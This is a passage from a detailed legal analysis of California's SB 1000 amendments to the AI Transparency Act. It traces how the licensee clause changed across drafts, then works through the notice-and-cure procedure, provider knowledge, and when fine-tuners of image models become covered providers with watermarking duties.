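Three academics tested 50 products and then published their detection software, so a large provider could test the products of its main licensees. The Act gives it little reason to do so, because finding a violation starts the 72-hour deadline and a provider that never looks has no duty under this rule. Hosts have much the same incentive not to look.

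State officials are unlikely to do this work themselves. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that the California Department of Justice estimated it would need two deputy attorneys general, an analyst and a legal secretary to enforce AB 853, including the parts on platforms and cameras. Reaching the companies may also be difficult. The Maastricht survey included 30 apps and websites built on other companies' models, and Rijsbosch and colleagues traced only five of them to the United States.

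Rijsbosch and colleagues favor putting robust marks in the models themselves and protecting them through license terms, because only a few companies make advanced image models. This would help most with hosted models, where the developer keeps control. For downloaded weights, the experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may remove even a well-designed mark, so someone has to check the modified model and, if necessary, mark its output again. The fine-tuner is in the best position to do this, and SB 1000 may require it by making many fine-tuners providers in their own right. Their duty to mark would then apply even if the original developer didn't know about the change.

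## February to September 2026: the drafts and the dispute over who polices licensees

Senator Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026, less than six months before the Act was due to take effect. The first version still required providers to revoke the license of anyone who disabled the marks, but gave them half as long to do it. The legislature did not drop compulsory revocation until 21 August, when the old rule was already in force.

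The successive texts, which CalMatters publishes side by side, changed the licensee clause as follows.

| Text | Required in the license | Provider's duty | Licensee's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | Licensee keeps the system capable of marking | Revoke within 96 hours | Stop using the system |
| 9 February and 26 March | Licensee ensures the system includes provenance data, where feasible | Revoke within 48 hours | Stop using the system |
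| 9 June | System stays compliant, where feasible; provider may end authorization | End authorization within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | Stop using the system or making it available |
| 21 August (enacted) | No terms, but the provider tells the licensee its obligations | End authorization or send a notice within 72 hours, if the licensee is identifiable | After a notice, repair or stop, and report within 96 hours |

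### The 48-hour drafts

The February text would have given a provider 48 hours, weekends included, to revoke the license after learning of a violation. The Senate's privacy committee noted the shorter deadline in its analysis for an April hearing but gave no reason for it. Becker's statement in the same document does not mention licensees.

The draft also tightened the contract term by requiring the licensee to ensure that the system's output included provenance data, not just that the system could mark it. The bill now defined provenance data as information in a widely adopted standard format. But the provider still had to revoke the license only if the licensee had made the system incapable of marking its output. If the licensee only switched the marks off, it would have broken its contract, but the provider could have decided whether to act.

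Because the same draft removed the million-user threshold, a two-person startup would have had the same 48 hours as Google. The March amendments did not change the licensee clause, and the Senate passed that version 33 to 1 on 19 May.

### The June draft and its two compulsory terms

Becker's amendments of 9 June changed nearly every part of the clause. They set the deadline at 72 hours, the figure in the 2024 bill until its last amendment. They limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees, so a provider would not have to act against any it could not identify. They also added a paragraph stating that providers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do.

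Licensees got a wider duty than under SB 942, which had mentioned only use. A licensee that lost its authorization had to stop both using the system and making it available, including copies and modified versions.

Every license also had to require the system to stay in compliance with the Act, where technically feasible. It also had to allow the provider to "revoke, suspend, or terminate" the licensee's authorization if the licensee changed the system so that it no longer complied. Orrick had found this contractual right to revoke missing from SB 942.

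The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the new licensing language would "ensure compatibility with common licensing practices", but did not identify those practices. Some of the new wording does fit common practice better. Someone who downloads a model accepts a standard license without negotiating, so "terms of the license" is more accurate than SB 942's "by contract". A provider can also end a customer's authorization to use a model while keeping the rest of their agreement in force, such as the customer's duty to pay its bills.

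The June draft, however, extended SB 942's conflict with irrevocable open-source licenses from the largest providers to every maker of a publicly accessible GenAI system. It required each of them to reserve a right of termination, which the plain Apache license does not allow. Read literally, the clause covered any GenAI system that a provider licensed, even text-only models, which have nothing to mark. This probably explains why GitHub and its allies waited until June 2026 to ask for changes.

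### TechNet's two requests

TechNet, the technology trade group that had criticized SB 942 in 2024, told the committee in June 2026 that it would support SB 1000 if the legislature amended it further. Two of the amendments it requested concerned licensees.

TechNet wanted a clear exemption for business-to-business uses. It argued that without one, a company supplying AI to other businesses could be liable for what its customers generated, despite having "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content produced".

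This argument is weak for hosted models. The Act penalizes a provider for failing to mark a picture, regardless of what the picture shows, and a provider that runs the model itself can mark every file without knowing what the customer is making. TechNet had a stronger argument for models that run on the customer's computers, but it asked for an exemption that would have covered both kinds of model.

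The exemption could also have left unmarked much of the AI content that consumers see, because advertising agencies and app makers are businesses that publish what they generate. In the Maastricht survey of 50 image generators, 15 used another company's model through an API. If the exemption had covered such arrangements, the model's developer would have had no duty to mark the images.

TechNet also asked for "direct compliance for third-party licensees". It complained that the bill put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers". It wanted the law to hold customers directly responsible for removing the marks, without relying on developers to punish them first.

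The enacted text contains no business-to-business exemption, but it largely meets the second request. A licensee that receives a notice now has its own statutory duty to repair the system or stop, and to report back. This duty begins only when the provider sends the notice, and the provider must tell the Attorney General if the licensee does not comply. Providers therefore still have to police the violations they know about, though they no longer have to cut the licensee off themselves.

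### The case for leaving the burden on providers

Supporters of provider responsibility made only partial arguments for it. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, praised the bill because it made all creators of generative AI "responsible for maintaining a functioning system to embed latent disclosures". Like TechNet, CITED wanted further amendments before fully supporting the bill, but its objections concerned visible labels and the definition of minor modifications. WITNESS defended only the provider's power to terminate licenses.

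A stronger argument, which neither group made, is that the provider chooses how durable the mark is and has less reason to pay for one that survives fine-tuning if losing it causes trouble only for the customer.

Cost is another reason to put the duty on large developers. In support of dropping the user threshold, Becker argued that following current provenance standards costs little compared with developing a model. That is surely true for a company that trains a large model from scratch, but less convincing for a hobbyist who fine-tunes one in an afternoon.

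Leaving providers to police licensees also costs the state little. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported in May, when the bill still relied on license revocation, that the California Department of Justice expected no significant cost. Because the bill covered more companies, the courts might have had to hear more cases, and each eight-hour court day would have cost about $10,500 in staff time.

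But providers have a conflict of interest as enforcers, since they may not want to lose a large customer. The argument for provider responsibility, like the earlier case for revocation, is also strongest for hosted models. TechNet was right that licensees should answer for their own changes to downloaded weights, but the Act applies the same procedure to hosted models and downloaded weights.

### Notice and cure arrives in August

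The amendments of 21 August dropped both compulsory license terms. A provider must now tell licensees about their obligations under the Act when it grants the license, but it can do so in a separate notice, leaving an Apache license unchanged. The provider may still end a licensee's authorization, which WITNESS wanted to keep, but it can choose to send a notice instead. The amendments also added the report to the Attorney General and removed the separate clause on injunctions against licensees.

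According to the Assembly's floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the "notice-and-cure" provision accounts for "common digital licensing practices". The Assembly committee used almost the same phrase in June to justify a draft that made a termination right compulsory. In August the phrase probably referred to open-source licenses, since the amendments removed the terms that conflicted with them.

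The official record does not confirm this. The analyses list no opposition to SB 1000 at any stage, and they do not list GitHub or its allies as supporters. The lists of supporters are incomplete, however, because they omit Google and Adobe, whose lobbyist spoke in favor of the bill at the Assembly committee's hearing on 16 June.

It is also unclear who proposed the chance to repair. TechNet did not ask for one in the passages of its letter that the committee quoted. At the June hearing, TechNet's representative Robert Boykin requested "a right to cure" for a different bill, on AI-generated performers in advertisements. He described it as one of several "standard guardrails", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). TechNet did not speak on SB 1000, and nobody at the hearing raised the licensee clause.

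The Assembly amended the bill on Friday, 21 August, and passed it 72–0 on Tuesday, 25 August. The Senate accepted the changes on 27 August, in a vote that the bill's history records as 40–0 in one entry and 39–0 in another. No committee held a hearing on the notice-and-cure procedure, so a court interpreting it will find very little explanation from the people who wrote it.

The August analysis repeats the Assembly Appropriations Committee's forecast of "potential minor costs" to the Department of Justice and contains no new estimate. The committee approved the bill on 1 July, seven weeks before the amendments required the Attorney General to set up a way to receive reports from providers.

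It is uncertain whether the final text satisfied TechNet. CalMatters lists both TechNet and CITED as unconditional supporters, but the last Senate analysis, whose list of positions was checked on 25 August, includes neither.

### Two months under the old rule

SB 1000 was an urgency bill, so it needed a two-thirds vote in each house and would take effect as soon as the Governor signed it. Becker hoped to replace the 2024 rules before anyone had to follow them. At the June hearing, John Doherty, the lobbyist for Google and Adobe, urged the legislature to finish before SB 942 took effect, "which will create confusion".

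SB 1000 did not become law before the 2024 rule came into force on 2 August. After the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill, it waited on the Assembly floor until the August amendments. The Governor received it on 2 September and signed it on 30 September.

During those two months, the 96-hour revocation rule still bound large providers, even after the Assembly and Senate votes, because the bill had not become law. A provider that warned the licensee and waited for a repair, as the bill before the Governor provided, would have violated the rule in force.

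If such a provider discovered a violation on 10 August, it had to revoke the license by 14 August. If it sent only a warning, it would have been 47 days late when SB 1000 took effect, which comes to $235,000 at $5,000 a day. SB 1000 blocked some lawsuits filed during the interim, but no provider could rely on that before the Governor signed the bill.

On 3 August, Morgan Lewis told clients in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that the 96-hour rule applied but that SB 1000 might shorten the deadline to 72 hours. The firm advised companies with large user bases to evaluate their compliance strategies immediately. It also advised companies to check the status of SB 1000 before setting up or updating their compliance programs.

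The trade publication TechInformed also reported the 72-hour termination deadline, noting that on 10 August the bill was item 61 on the list awaiting a final Assembly vote. On 21 August the legislature made termination optional. A company that had already rewritten its licenses to fit the June draft would have added a termination clause that the final law does not require, though the clause would still be useful if the provider chose to end a licensee's authorization.

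A large provider writing a new commercial license in late August could have satisfied both SB 942 and SB 1000. The license needed a term obliging the licensee to keep the system capable of marking, which SB 942 still required, and a notice of the licensee's obligations, which SB 1000 would require. Open-weight releases were harder, because SB 942's contract term did not fit the unmodified Apache license. A large provider that wanted to publish an image model under that license had a good reason to wait for the Governor's signature.

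SB 1000 has no special rule for violations that a provider discovered shortly before the law took effect. If a large provider learned of a violation at noon on 28 September, the old rule required it to revoke the license by noon on 2 October, while the new deadline, 72 hours after discovery, was noon on 1 October. Ending the licensee's authorization by the earlier deadline would have satisfied both rules, but sending a notice would have satisfied only the new one.

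The 72-hour deadline is harder to apply to older discoveries, especially those by smaller providers, which had no duty before 30 September. If a smaller provider had known since July that a licensee's system no longer marked its images, the 72 hours from discovery had passed long before the law applied to that provider. The provider could argue that the duty covers only later discoveries. However, the duty applies to a provider that "knows" of a violation, and this provider still knew on 30 September. A court could reasonably count the 72 hours from that day, so a cautious provider would have acted by 3 October.

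## The enacted procedure, step by step

SB 1000 sets out the licensee rules in the five paragraphs of section 22757.3(b), which CalMatters publishes in full. The provider must tell each licensee about the licensee's obligations when granting the license. The rest of the procedure starts only if the licensee changes the system and the provider finds out.

Suppose a greeting-card company licenses an image model and runs it on its own servers, using the provider's software. While rewriting part of that software, an engineer accidentally removes the step that adds the marks. At 9:00 on Monday, the engineer phones the provider's support line, explains what happened and asks for help.

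The provider now has 72 hours, until 9:00 on Thursday, to end the company's authorization or send the company a notice. If the company receives a notice at 9:00 on Thursday, it has 96 hours, until 9:00 the following Monday, to report that it has repaired the system or stopped using and offering it. If the notice arrives as soon as the provider sends it, the procedure takes at most seven days from discovery to report.

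The 2024 rule, found in the older text of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, would have treated the same facts differently.

| Latest time | 2024 rule | SB 1000, provider sends a notice | SB 1000, provider terminates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9:00 | No step due | Company receives the notice | Authorization ends |
| Friday 9:00 | License ends and the company must stop | No step due | No step due |
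| Monday 9:00 | No step due | Company reports that it has repaired or stopped | No step due |
| Afterwards | Officials can seek an injunction if the company carries on | Provider tells the Attorney General if the company did not report, or reported doing neither | No further step under section 22757.3(b) |

Under the 2024 rule, the company would have lost its license by Friday morning even if the engineer could have restored the marks in ten minutes. Under SB 1000, the provider must react a day sooner, but the company can keep its license and its service. Unmarked cards may reach the public for up to three days longer, which seems a reasonable tradeoff because the old rule discouraged calls like the engineer's.

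Weekends count toward both deadlines. In this example, a provider that uses all of its 72 hours leaves the company only two working days, Thursday and Friday, to find the fault. If the provider sent the notice on Monday morning, the company would have until Friday morning.

### The notice that comes with the license

Paragraph (1) requires the provider to notify a licensee of its "obligations under this chapter" when it provides the license. The Act imposes very few obligations on licensees as such. After receiving a notice of noncompliance, they must repair the system or stop, and report back.

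The Act does not directly forbid a licensee to remove the marks. SB 942 dealt with removal through a required contract term, which SB 1000 lacks. A licensee that is not a provider can therefore remove the marks without violating the Act, and its statutory duties begin only when it receives a notice. A provider that wants to forbid removal from the start has to write that into the license.

A provider could probably comply with paragraph (1) by restating those few duties in two sentences. A more useful notice would also explain:

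- where to send the report, and which address the provider will use for its own notices;
- which part of the system adds the marks, and how to check them with the verification tool after a change;
- that the provider may end the licensee's authorization instead of giving it a chance to repair;
- that a licensee that modifies the system and offers it to the public may become a provider, with a provider's duties.

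The provider may have to warn licensees about becoming providers themselves, because "obligations under this chapter" could include every duty licensees have under the Act, in any role. On a narrower reading, the phrase covers only the duties they have as licensees. A general warning should be enough on either reading, because the provider usually cannot know what each licensee will do with the system.

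Read literally, paragraph (1) covers text-only models, as the June draft did, but a licensee can hardly make such a model noncompliant.

The words "when it provides the license" suggest that providers need not write to everyone who already had a license on 30 September 2026. Doing so would still be sensible, because a licensee that does not know about the 96-hour deadline is more likely to miss it, and the later notice of noncompliance does not have to mention the deadline.

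A developer that publishes open weights cannot contact each person who downloads them, but paragraph (1) does not require licensees to sign or reply. The developer could put the notice in a file beside the license and repeat it on the download page. The Apache License already provides for a text file called NOTICE, whose contents are informational and do not change the license terms, so the developer can use it to inform licensees without making the license less open.

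The notice may get lost when people pass the model on. Under Black Forest Labs' terms, for example, someone who receives a copy from a third party gets a license directly from Black Forest Labs, so the company has arguably provided a license to a person it has never dealt with. Only a notice that stays with the files can reach that person. Apache requires people who distribute modified versions to keep the attribution notices in the NOTICE file, but a fine-tuner could reasonably conclude that a paragraph on California law is not an attribution notice and delete it. A developer with its own license can avoid this by putting the notice in the license text, if the license requires anyone who shares the model to include that text.

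If The Build is right that releasing weights under a permissive license creates no licensees, the developer owes nobody a notice. But including a one-paragraph notice with the download takes little effort and avoids relying on an untested reading of the law.

### What the provider has to know

The 72-hour duty applies only if the provider "knows" that an identifiable licensee has changed the system and that the change has made it noncompliant. An unmarked image proves neither, since a user may have removed the mark afterwards. Even a reliable report that a licensee's app produces unmarked images does not prove that the licensee changed the system.

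Under paragraph (5), the subdivision does not require a provider to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" a licensee's use or modification of the system. A provider that receives a vague tip apparently does not have to test the app, ask the licensee for an explanation or look at its code.

Paragraph (5) gives the provider less protection when someone sends it complete evidence. Suppose a competitor sends the provider 20 unmarked images and the licensee's published code, which lacks the marking step. If an employee reads the message, the provider knows. If the provider deliberately refuses to open it, a court could still treat that refusal as knowledge despite paragraph (5), as it could with a hosting site.

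Providers will also receive some evidence from users. Section 22757.2 requires them to collect user feedback on how well their verification tools work and to use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve the tools. Someone who makes a picture in a licensee's app and finds that the tool does not recognize it has good reason to complain. One such complaint may prove little, but several that name the same app and describe when the marks disappeared come closer to giving the provider knowledge.

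The engineer in the example told a support worker about the change, and that worker may never have heard of the Act. California law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn and ought to pass on, so the 72 hours probably began with the phone call, even if the legal department did not hear about it until Wednesday. The Build describes "knowingly", the test for hosting sites, as "a fact about your internal processes", and this is also true of a provider's knowledge here. A provider needs a way to pass such reports quickly to the people who send notices.

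The 72-hour deadline runs from "discovering the licensee's action", but the starting point is unclear when a provider learns the facts in stages. A provider may learn on Monday that a licensee has fine-tuned its model and only on Friday that the new version no longer marks its images. If the "action" is the fine-tuning, the deadline passed on Thursday, before the provider had any duty. It is more sensible to read "action" as a modification that breaks compliance, so that the 72 hours begin on Friday.

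Paragraph (5) limits only what subdivision (b) requires. Subdivision (a) separately requires a provider to mark content that "the covered provider's GenAI system" creates. An official could argue that the copy on the card company's servers is still the provider's system, and that the provider is therefore liable for every unmarked card, whether or not it knew about the change. But under that reading, a provider would get little benefit from a rule that requires it to act only on known violations. A court would more likely hold that subdivision (b) alone governs the provider's responsibility for systems modified by licensees.

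### Changes that break compliance

Under SB 1000, the test is whether the modified system "no longer complies with this chapter". This is broader than the 2024 test, which was whether the system could still include a disclosure. If changing a setting counts as modifying the system, the new test should cover even a licensee that keeps the marking code but switches it off.

The phrase is awkward because most of the Act's duties fall on people and companies. Subdivision (a) fairly clearly requires a system to put a mark that meets the listed criteria on its images, video and audio. It is less clear whether "this chapter" brings in any other requirements.

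A provider may rely on another company's verification tool, but only if users can find it easily through the interface of the provider's system. If a licensee redesigned that interface and dropped the link, but every image still carried a correct mark, the 2024 rule would not have applied. Under SB 1000, an official could argue that the system no longer complies with the chapter. The licensee could answer that the duty to offer a tool belongs to the provider, which can meet it through its own interface. The licensee's answer seems stronger, because section 22757.2 regulates what the provider offers to users. A provider that wants to be safe can still require licensees to keep the link.

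File processing causes a more common problem. WITNESS explained in its August letter that Content Credentials are tied to a file's exact bytes, so cropping an image or saving it in another format breaks the link between the credentials and the image. It reviewed credentials on major platforms and found that this was among the most common ways they were lost. WITNESS asked the legislature to require that any system that makes such an edit also produce an updated mark linked to the original, and to put the same requirement in license terms, but the legislature did neither.

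A licensee might build a resizing step into the licensed system that removes the credentials from every picture. The exception for "minor modification" does not clearly cover this, because the system also created the picture, and created content needs a mark. If the licensee instead resizes the finished file in a separate program, it has probably not modified the licensed system. The public gets the same unmarked picture either way, but only the built-in step seems likely to trigger the procedure.

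Technical feasibility could narrow the new test. A provider must include marks only as far as technically feasible, so a system that cannot feasibly add them still complies. A licensee that shrinks a model to run on a phone might argue that the smaller system complies because the marking step no longer fits. If that argument succeeded, licensees could escape the rule by choosing designs that leave no room for marks. A court could prevent this by asking whether the licensee could feasibly have built the phone version with marks, rather than whether the finished version can add them.

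### Which licensees are identifiable

The Act does not define "identifiable". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) says the word clarifies that providers need to respond only to violations by identifiable licensees, but does not explain how much a provider must know about a licensee for the licensee to be identifiable. The word plainly covers a company with a signed contract, but not someone who downloaded the weights without logging in and posts images anonymously.

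It is less clear whether a licensee known only by a username is identifiable. On a strict reading, the provider must be able to find out who the person or company is. On a practical reading, the provider only needs to be able to single the licensee out and reach them, for example by messaging the account that posted the altered model. The practical reading fits the new procedure better, since a provider can send a notice without knowing the recipient's legal name. The reporting step that follows gives the strict reading some support, because the Attorney General can do little with a report about a username.

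It is also unclear how much effort a provider must make to identify who changed a model. "Identifiable" normally includes people who can be identified with some effort, and paragraph (5) excuses the provider only from inquiring into a licensee's "use or modification" of the system. An official could therefore argue that a provider with a list of downloaders' email addresses must check it for a match. The provider would reply that asking who changed a model is part of inquiring into the change. A court might well expect the provider to search its own records but not to search the internet for someone it doesn't know.

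This gives open-weight developers a reason to know less about their users. A developer that requires people to log in and accept its terms before downloading will have more identifiable licensees, and so more notices to send, than one that allows anonymous downloads.

### Ending the license or sending a notice

The provider may either terminate or give notice, and the licensee has no right to a repair period. Despite the label "notice-and-cure", the provider in the example could lawfully have ended the card company's authorization on Thursday without warning. A licensee that depends on a model should negotiate a guaranteed repair period in its contract, short enough that the provider can still meet the 72-hour deadline if it decides to terminate.

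If the company repairs the system on Tuesday, before the provider has done anything, it is unclear whether the provider still has to act. The 2024 rule left the same question open, and the safe course then was to revoke the license. The safe course now is to send the notice anyway, and the company can reply that it has made the repair.

A notice must cover the licensee's noncompliance and the provider's duty to report it to the Attorney General if the licensee does not respond as required. It need not mention the licensee's duty to repair or stop, or its 96-hour deadline to report. A provider that wants an answer will add both, describe the fault, and give an address for the reply. It should not omit the warning about the Attorney General, because the licensee could argue that an incomplete message is not "a notice under paragraph (2)" and so creates no duties.

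The provider must "notify" the licensee within 72 hours, while the licensee's 96 hours run from "receipt". If the provider mails a letter on Wednesday and it arrives on Friday, the licensee could say that it was notified a day late. Email avoids most of this problem. If the account is anonymous, the provider may never be able to prove that anyone received the message, and the licensee's deadline may never start.

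GitHub objected that developers of open models would have to revoke licenses because of what downstream users did. The option to send a notice addresses much of this objection, since developers can now meet their duty by sending one and leave the license in force. The Act itself imposes the recipient's duty to repair or stop.

#### The terminated licensee

If the provider ends a licensee's authorization without sending a notice, the licensee seems to have no duty under section 22757.3(b) to stop using and offering the system. The June draft expressly imposed that duty on terminated licensees. In August the legislature deleted the words about termination and rewrote the sentence to cover a licensee "that receives a notice under paragraph (2)".

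A court could try to close the gap by treating the termination letter as such a notice, which works if the letter contains both required items. An ordinary termination letter probably does not count, because paragraph (2) presents termination and notice as alternatives and uses "notify" only for the second. No legislative analysis explains the deletion, so it may have been accidental.

The gap hardly matters for a hosted model, since the provider ends the licensee's access by closing the account. But a licensee with the weights on its own servers can keep running them, and the provider has to rely on contract or copyright law to stop it.

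Contract law helps if the license requires the licensee to stop using the system and delete its copies when its authorization ends. SB 1000 does not require such a term, though commercial licenses often have one. The provider could ask a court to order the licensee to stop, but may struggle to prove much financial loss, because unmarked pictures mainly harm the people they mislead. The Attorney General is not a party to the contract, so cannot sue for breach.

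**Copyright law** does not depend on such a term. Once permission ends, a licensee that copies, changes or distributes protected software infringes the owner's copyright, and federal courts in California treat loading a program into memory as making a copy. An infringement claim should work for the code that runs the model, but it is less certain for the weights, because American copyright protects human authorship and an automated training process produces them. The claim also depends on the provider having had the right to end the license, which is doubtful where the license is irrevocable.

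Kühn welcomed the change from "revoke" in SB 942 to "terminate" in SB 1000 because the GPL also uses "terminate." But the GPL ends automatically on a breach, and a provider that wants its license to do the same when someone removes the marks has to make keeping them a condition of the license.

Contract and copyright claims depend on the provider being willing to sue. The Act does not require the provider to sue, check whether the licensee has stopped, or tell the Attorney General about the termination. A provider that wants to avoid paperwork may therefore prefer to terminate a small customer's license by email.

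Writing to the legislature four days before the August amendments, WITNESS described termination as "what gives the disclosure regime any force" once a system leaves the provider's control. The enacted text nearly reverses this for downloaded weights, because a notice creates a duty under state law and can lead to a report to the Attorney General, while termination alone leaves any further action to the provider.

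A provider can avoid the gap by ending the licensee's authorization and sending a full notice in the same message, which paragraph (2) does not prohibit. The licensee then has a statutory duty to repair or stop, and since a repair would not restore its license, in practice it has to stop. The provider takes on the duty to report to the Attorney General, which is probably why few will do this unless they expect the licensee to resist.

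### What the 96 hours cover

Under paragraph (3), the licensee must repair the system or stop, and it "shall report which of those actions it took" within 96 hours of receiving the notice. Grammatically, the deadline applies to the report, so on this reading the Act sets no time limit for the repair.

Morrison Foerster reads the 96 hours as covering both the action and the report, which is probably right in practice because a licensee cannot report which action it "took" until it has taken one. If a licensee reports that it expects to finish the repair in two weeks, it has neither repaired the system nor stopped using it, so the provider has to tell the Attorney General.

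On a stricter reading, the duty to repair or stop begins when the notice arrives, and the 96 hours are only for paperwork. The card company would then violate the Act by selling unmarked cards on Friday while its engineer worked on the fault. A court would probably reject this reading because it would penalize a licensee for the time a repair takes, under a procedure designed to allow repairs. A cautious licensee can avoid the question by pausing the system at once.

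If a repair takes longer than four days, the licensee can also pause the system, report that it has done so, finish the repair and then restart. Restoring a marking step in software may take minutes, but training a watermark back into a model's weights can take much longer. The Act does not expressly allow a restart, but a repaired system complies, and the licensee still has its license if the provider only sent a notice. The licensee would be wise to tell the provider before restarting.

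A licensee that chooses to stop must "cease using or making available" the system. The natural meaning is that it must stop both, though someone might argue that the "or" lets it continue one. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking or drinking likewise means both. The duty includes "a copy or modified version", so a fine-tuner that shuts down its own service must also remove the altered weights it has posted for download.

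The licensee does not have to retrieve copies that other people have already downloaded. The Build criticized the June draft for assuming that one termination could "reach through a chain of recipients" and stop them all from republishing a model. The enacted duty binds only the licensee that received the notice. To reach others down the chain, the provider would have to send separate notices, which it is required to do only if they modified the system themselves and it knows who they are.

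### When the provider must tell the Attorney General

Paragraph (4) requires the provider to report a licensee to the Attorney General if the licensee sends it no report, or reports that it neither repaired the system nor stopped. The provider does not have to decide whether the licensee's excuse is good. If the card company writes that it disagrees with the notice and will continue, the provider must report it, even if the provider now suspects that the company is right.

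A late report is less straightforward. If the company writes at 11:00 on Monday that it repaired the system on Saturday, the provider has received a report, but strictly not one "pursuant to paragraph (3)", which required it by 9:00. A provider that wants to avoid any dispute would report the delay and mention the repair. Many would understandably not report it, and an official seems unlikely to object once the marks are back.

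The procedure has a larger gap when a licensee falsely reports a repair. Paragraph (5) allows the provider to accept the report without checking it. If the provider later learns the truth, neither situation in paragraph (4) clearly applies, because the provider received a report and the report described a repair. The better view is that the provider again knows about a noncompliant system, so a new 72-hour period begins and it must terminate or send another notice. The provider can also tell the Attorney General voluntarily, and a licensee that lied has still broken its duty under paragraph (3).

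The Act gives the provider 72 hours and the licensee 96, but it sets no deadline for the report to the Attorney General. A court would probably require the provider to report within a reasonable time. That should be a matter of days, because the provider already knows everything it has to report, namely that the licensee missed its deadline or gave an unsatisfactory answer. In the example, reporting by the Thursday after the missed deadline would give the provider another 72 hours, the same time it had to send the notice. A provider could argue that it may report whenever it likes, but that reading would let it protect an important customer for months.

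## When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

SB 1000 deleted the words "that has over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users" from the definition of a covered provider. A person who fine-tunes an image model and offers the result to the public may therefore owe a provider's duties from the first day, even if no upstream developer ever contacts them. The notice-and-cure procedure, by contrast, applies to a fine-tuner only after the original developer learns that the model was changed.

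The Senate's privacy committee explained in its analysis for the April 2026 hearing that the deletion was meant to make the marking duty "also fall on those who download and modify open-source systems". The Senate's May floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, repeats that explanation. The August floor analysis omits it, although the definition had not changed in between.

SB 1000 gives new providers no grace period. If a modified model was already online on 30 September, its maker became a provider that day, assuming that a modified model counts. The maker's location does not matter. The test is whether people in California can access the system, so a student in Lyon who posts a model on a public website meets it.

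### Whether changing a model counts as producing one

A covered provider "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a GenAI system. The Act does not specify whether changing an existing system counts as any of these.

On the broad reading, anyone who offers the public a modified model is a provider. The catch-all phrase "otherwise produces" supports this reading, as does the definition of a GenAI system as an AI whose output resembles its training data. A model fine-tuned on botanical drawings produces similar drawings, even if the original model was never trained on them, so it is arguably a new system under that definition.

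The open-source coalition assumed the broad reading in June. According to GitHub, the coalition argued in its letter that compulsory revocation was unnecessary because developers who modify and deploy AI systems are "already directly covered by the law". Most of those developers would be covered only once SB 1000 had removed the threshold. The coalition's members also had an interest in the argument, since it moved responsibility from them to the fine-tuners.

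On the narrow reading, only substantial production makes a company a provider. The best support for this reading is AB 2013, another 2024 California law, which requires developers of generative AI to document their training data. It defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3110*). Because the legislature included modification in AB 2013 but left it out of the Act in the same year, a court could infer that the omission was deliberate. The Act also has a separate category with lighter duties, the licensee, for someone who modifies another company's system.

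However, the Act uses "otherwise produces" where AB 2013 uses only "produces", and the extra word may cover what AB 2013 covers with "substantially modifies". The Act's definition of a camera manufacturer also suggests that fine-tuners may be covered. It excludes anyone "exclusively engaged in the assembly of a capture device", but the legislature wrote no similar exclusion for people who build on other companies' models.

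Even if courts adopt the narrow reading, it might not help many fine-tuners. A court could define substantial work by borrowing from AB 2013, which treats a modification as substantial if it "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. Foley & Lardner's *I Build Generative AI Technology* says that fine-tuning a third party's model can bring developers under AB 2013. Goodwin (2025) warns that the law could reach "a vast array of businesses" for the same reason. Under this test, someone who fine-tunes a model to draw in a new style would be a provider, while someone who only compresses it to fit on a laptop probably would not.

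The broad reading seems likely to prevail against an ordinary fine-tuner, because the Senate committee described exactly this kind of person. It is much weaker for trivial changes, such as converting a model to another file format, because they hardly produce a GenAI system.

### The duties, and the double status

A fine-tuner who is a provider must do three main things:

- put a latent disclosure in every image, video or audio file that the system creates or alters, apart from minor modifications;
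- offer the public a free disclosure verification tool, or direct users to someone else's;
- tell its own licensees about their obligations, and follow the notice-and-cure procedure when it applies.

A small developer can use someone else's tool instead of running a public checking service indefinitely. Users must be able to find that tool easily through the system's interface, so an app can put a link beside the download button. A file of weights has no interface. The nearest equivalent is a link on the download page, but it is uncertain whether that would meet the requirement.

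Small developers could easily miss a clause in the same section that bars a provider from making access to its system depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". Compliance takes almost no information about users, so the clause, read literally, would stop a hobbyist's app from requiring an email address before it makes a picture, and a paid service from requiring a name for billing. Morrison Foerster summarizes it in equally broad terms. The legislature probably meant data collected for marking and verification, since the clause is in the section on the tool, but the wording covers the GenAI system too. A developer that points users to a third-party tool could also argue that this satisfies the whole section, including this clause, because the Act lets a provider satisfy "the requirements of this section" that way.

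A fine-tuner that becomes a provider is still a licensee of the original developer. Suppose a fine-tuned video app has produced unmarked clips for a month when the original developer finds out and sends a notice. The app's owner has 96 hours as a licensee to report that it has repaired the system or stopped, but as a provider it has already been violating the Act for a month. If the developer never finds out, the owner has no duties as a licensee but is still violating the Act as a provider.

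The owner could argue that the legislature created a chance to repair a fault, and that penalizing the same fault under another provision defeats that purpose. This argument has some merit, since the same bill introduced both rules. But the Senate committee wanted the marking duty to fall directly on modifiers, which would not happen if the duty began only with a notice from upstream.

### Whose name the mark should carry

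If the fine-tuner is a provider, the mark should name the fine-tuner as the provider, and the version information should identify the modified model. A mark that names only the original developer would attribute the pictures to a developer that did not make the modified model and may never have seen it.

If a fine-tuner replaces the original mark, the original developer's tool may no longer recognize the output. The safest course is to keep any inherited watermark and add metadata that names the fine-tuner. If the fine-tuner's software receives a file with a signed record, it can also link its own record to that one, as WITNESS recommends for edited files. If there is no earlier record, the fine-tuner can name the base model in the version information, for example "Herbarium 1.2, fine-tuned from FLUX.2 [dev]". SB 942 required a "version number", which left less room to name the base model.

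A company can easily maintain the permanent website that a short mark links to. But if a hobbyist lets a domain name expire, every mark that relied on it loses most of its meaning. A page on a large hosting site may last longer, though the hobbyist does not control it.

The Act does not specify whether an individual must use a legal name, but a legal name is personal information, which the verification tool may not display without the person's express consent. This hardly mattered when every provider had a million users, because providers were companies. An individual can avoid the conflict by using a trade name, which should satisfy the Act if it clearly identifies one provider.

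### Five fine-tuners

The table applies the broad reading to five common arrangements.

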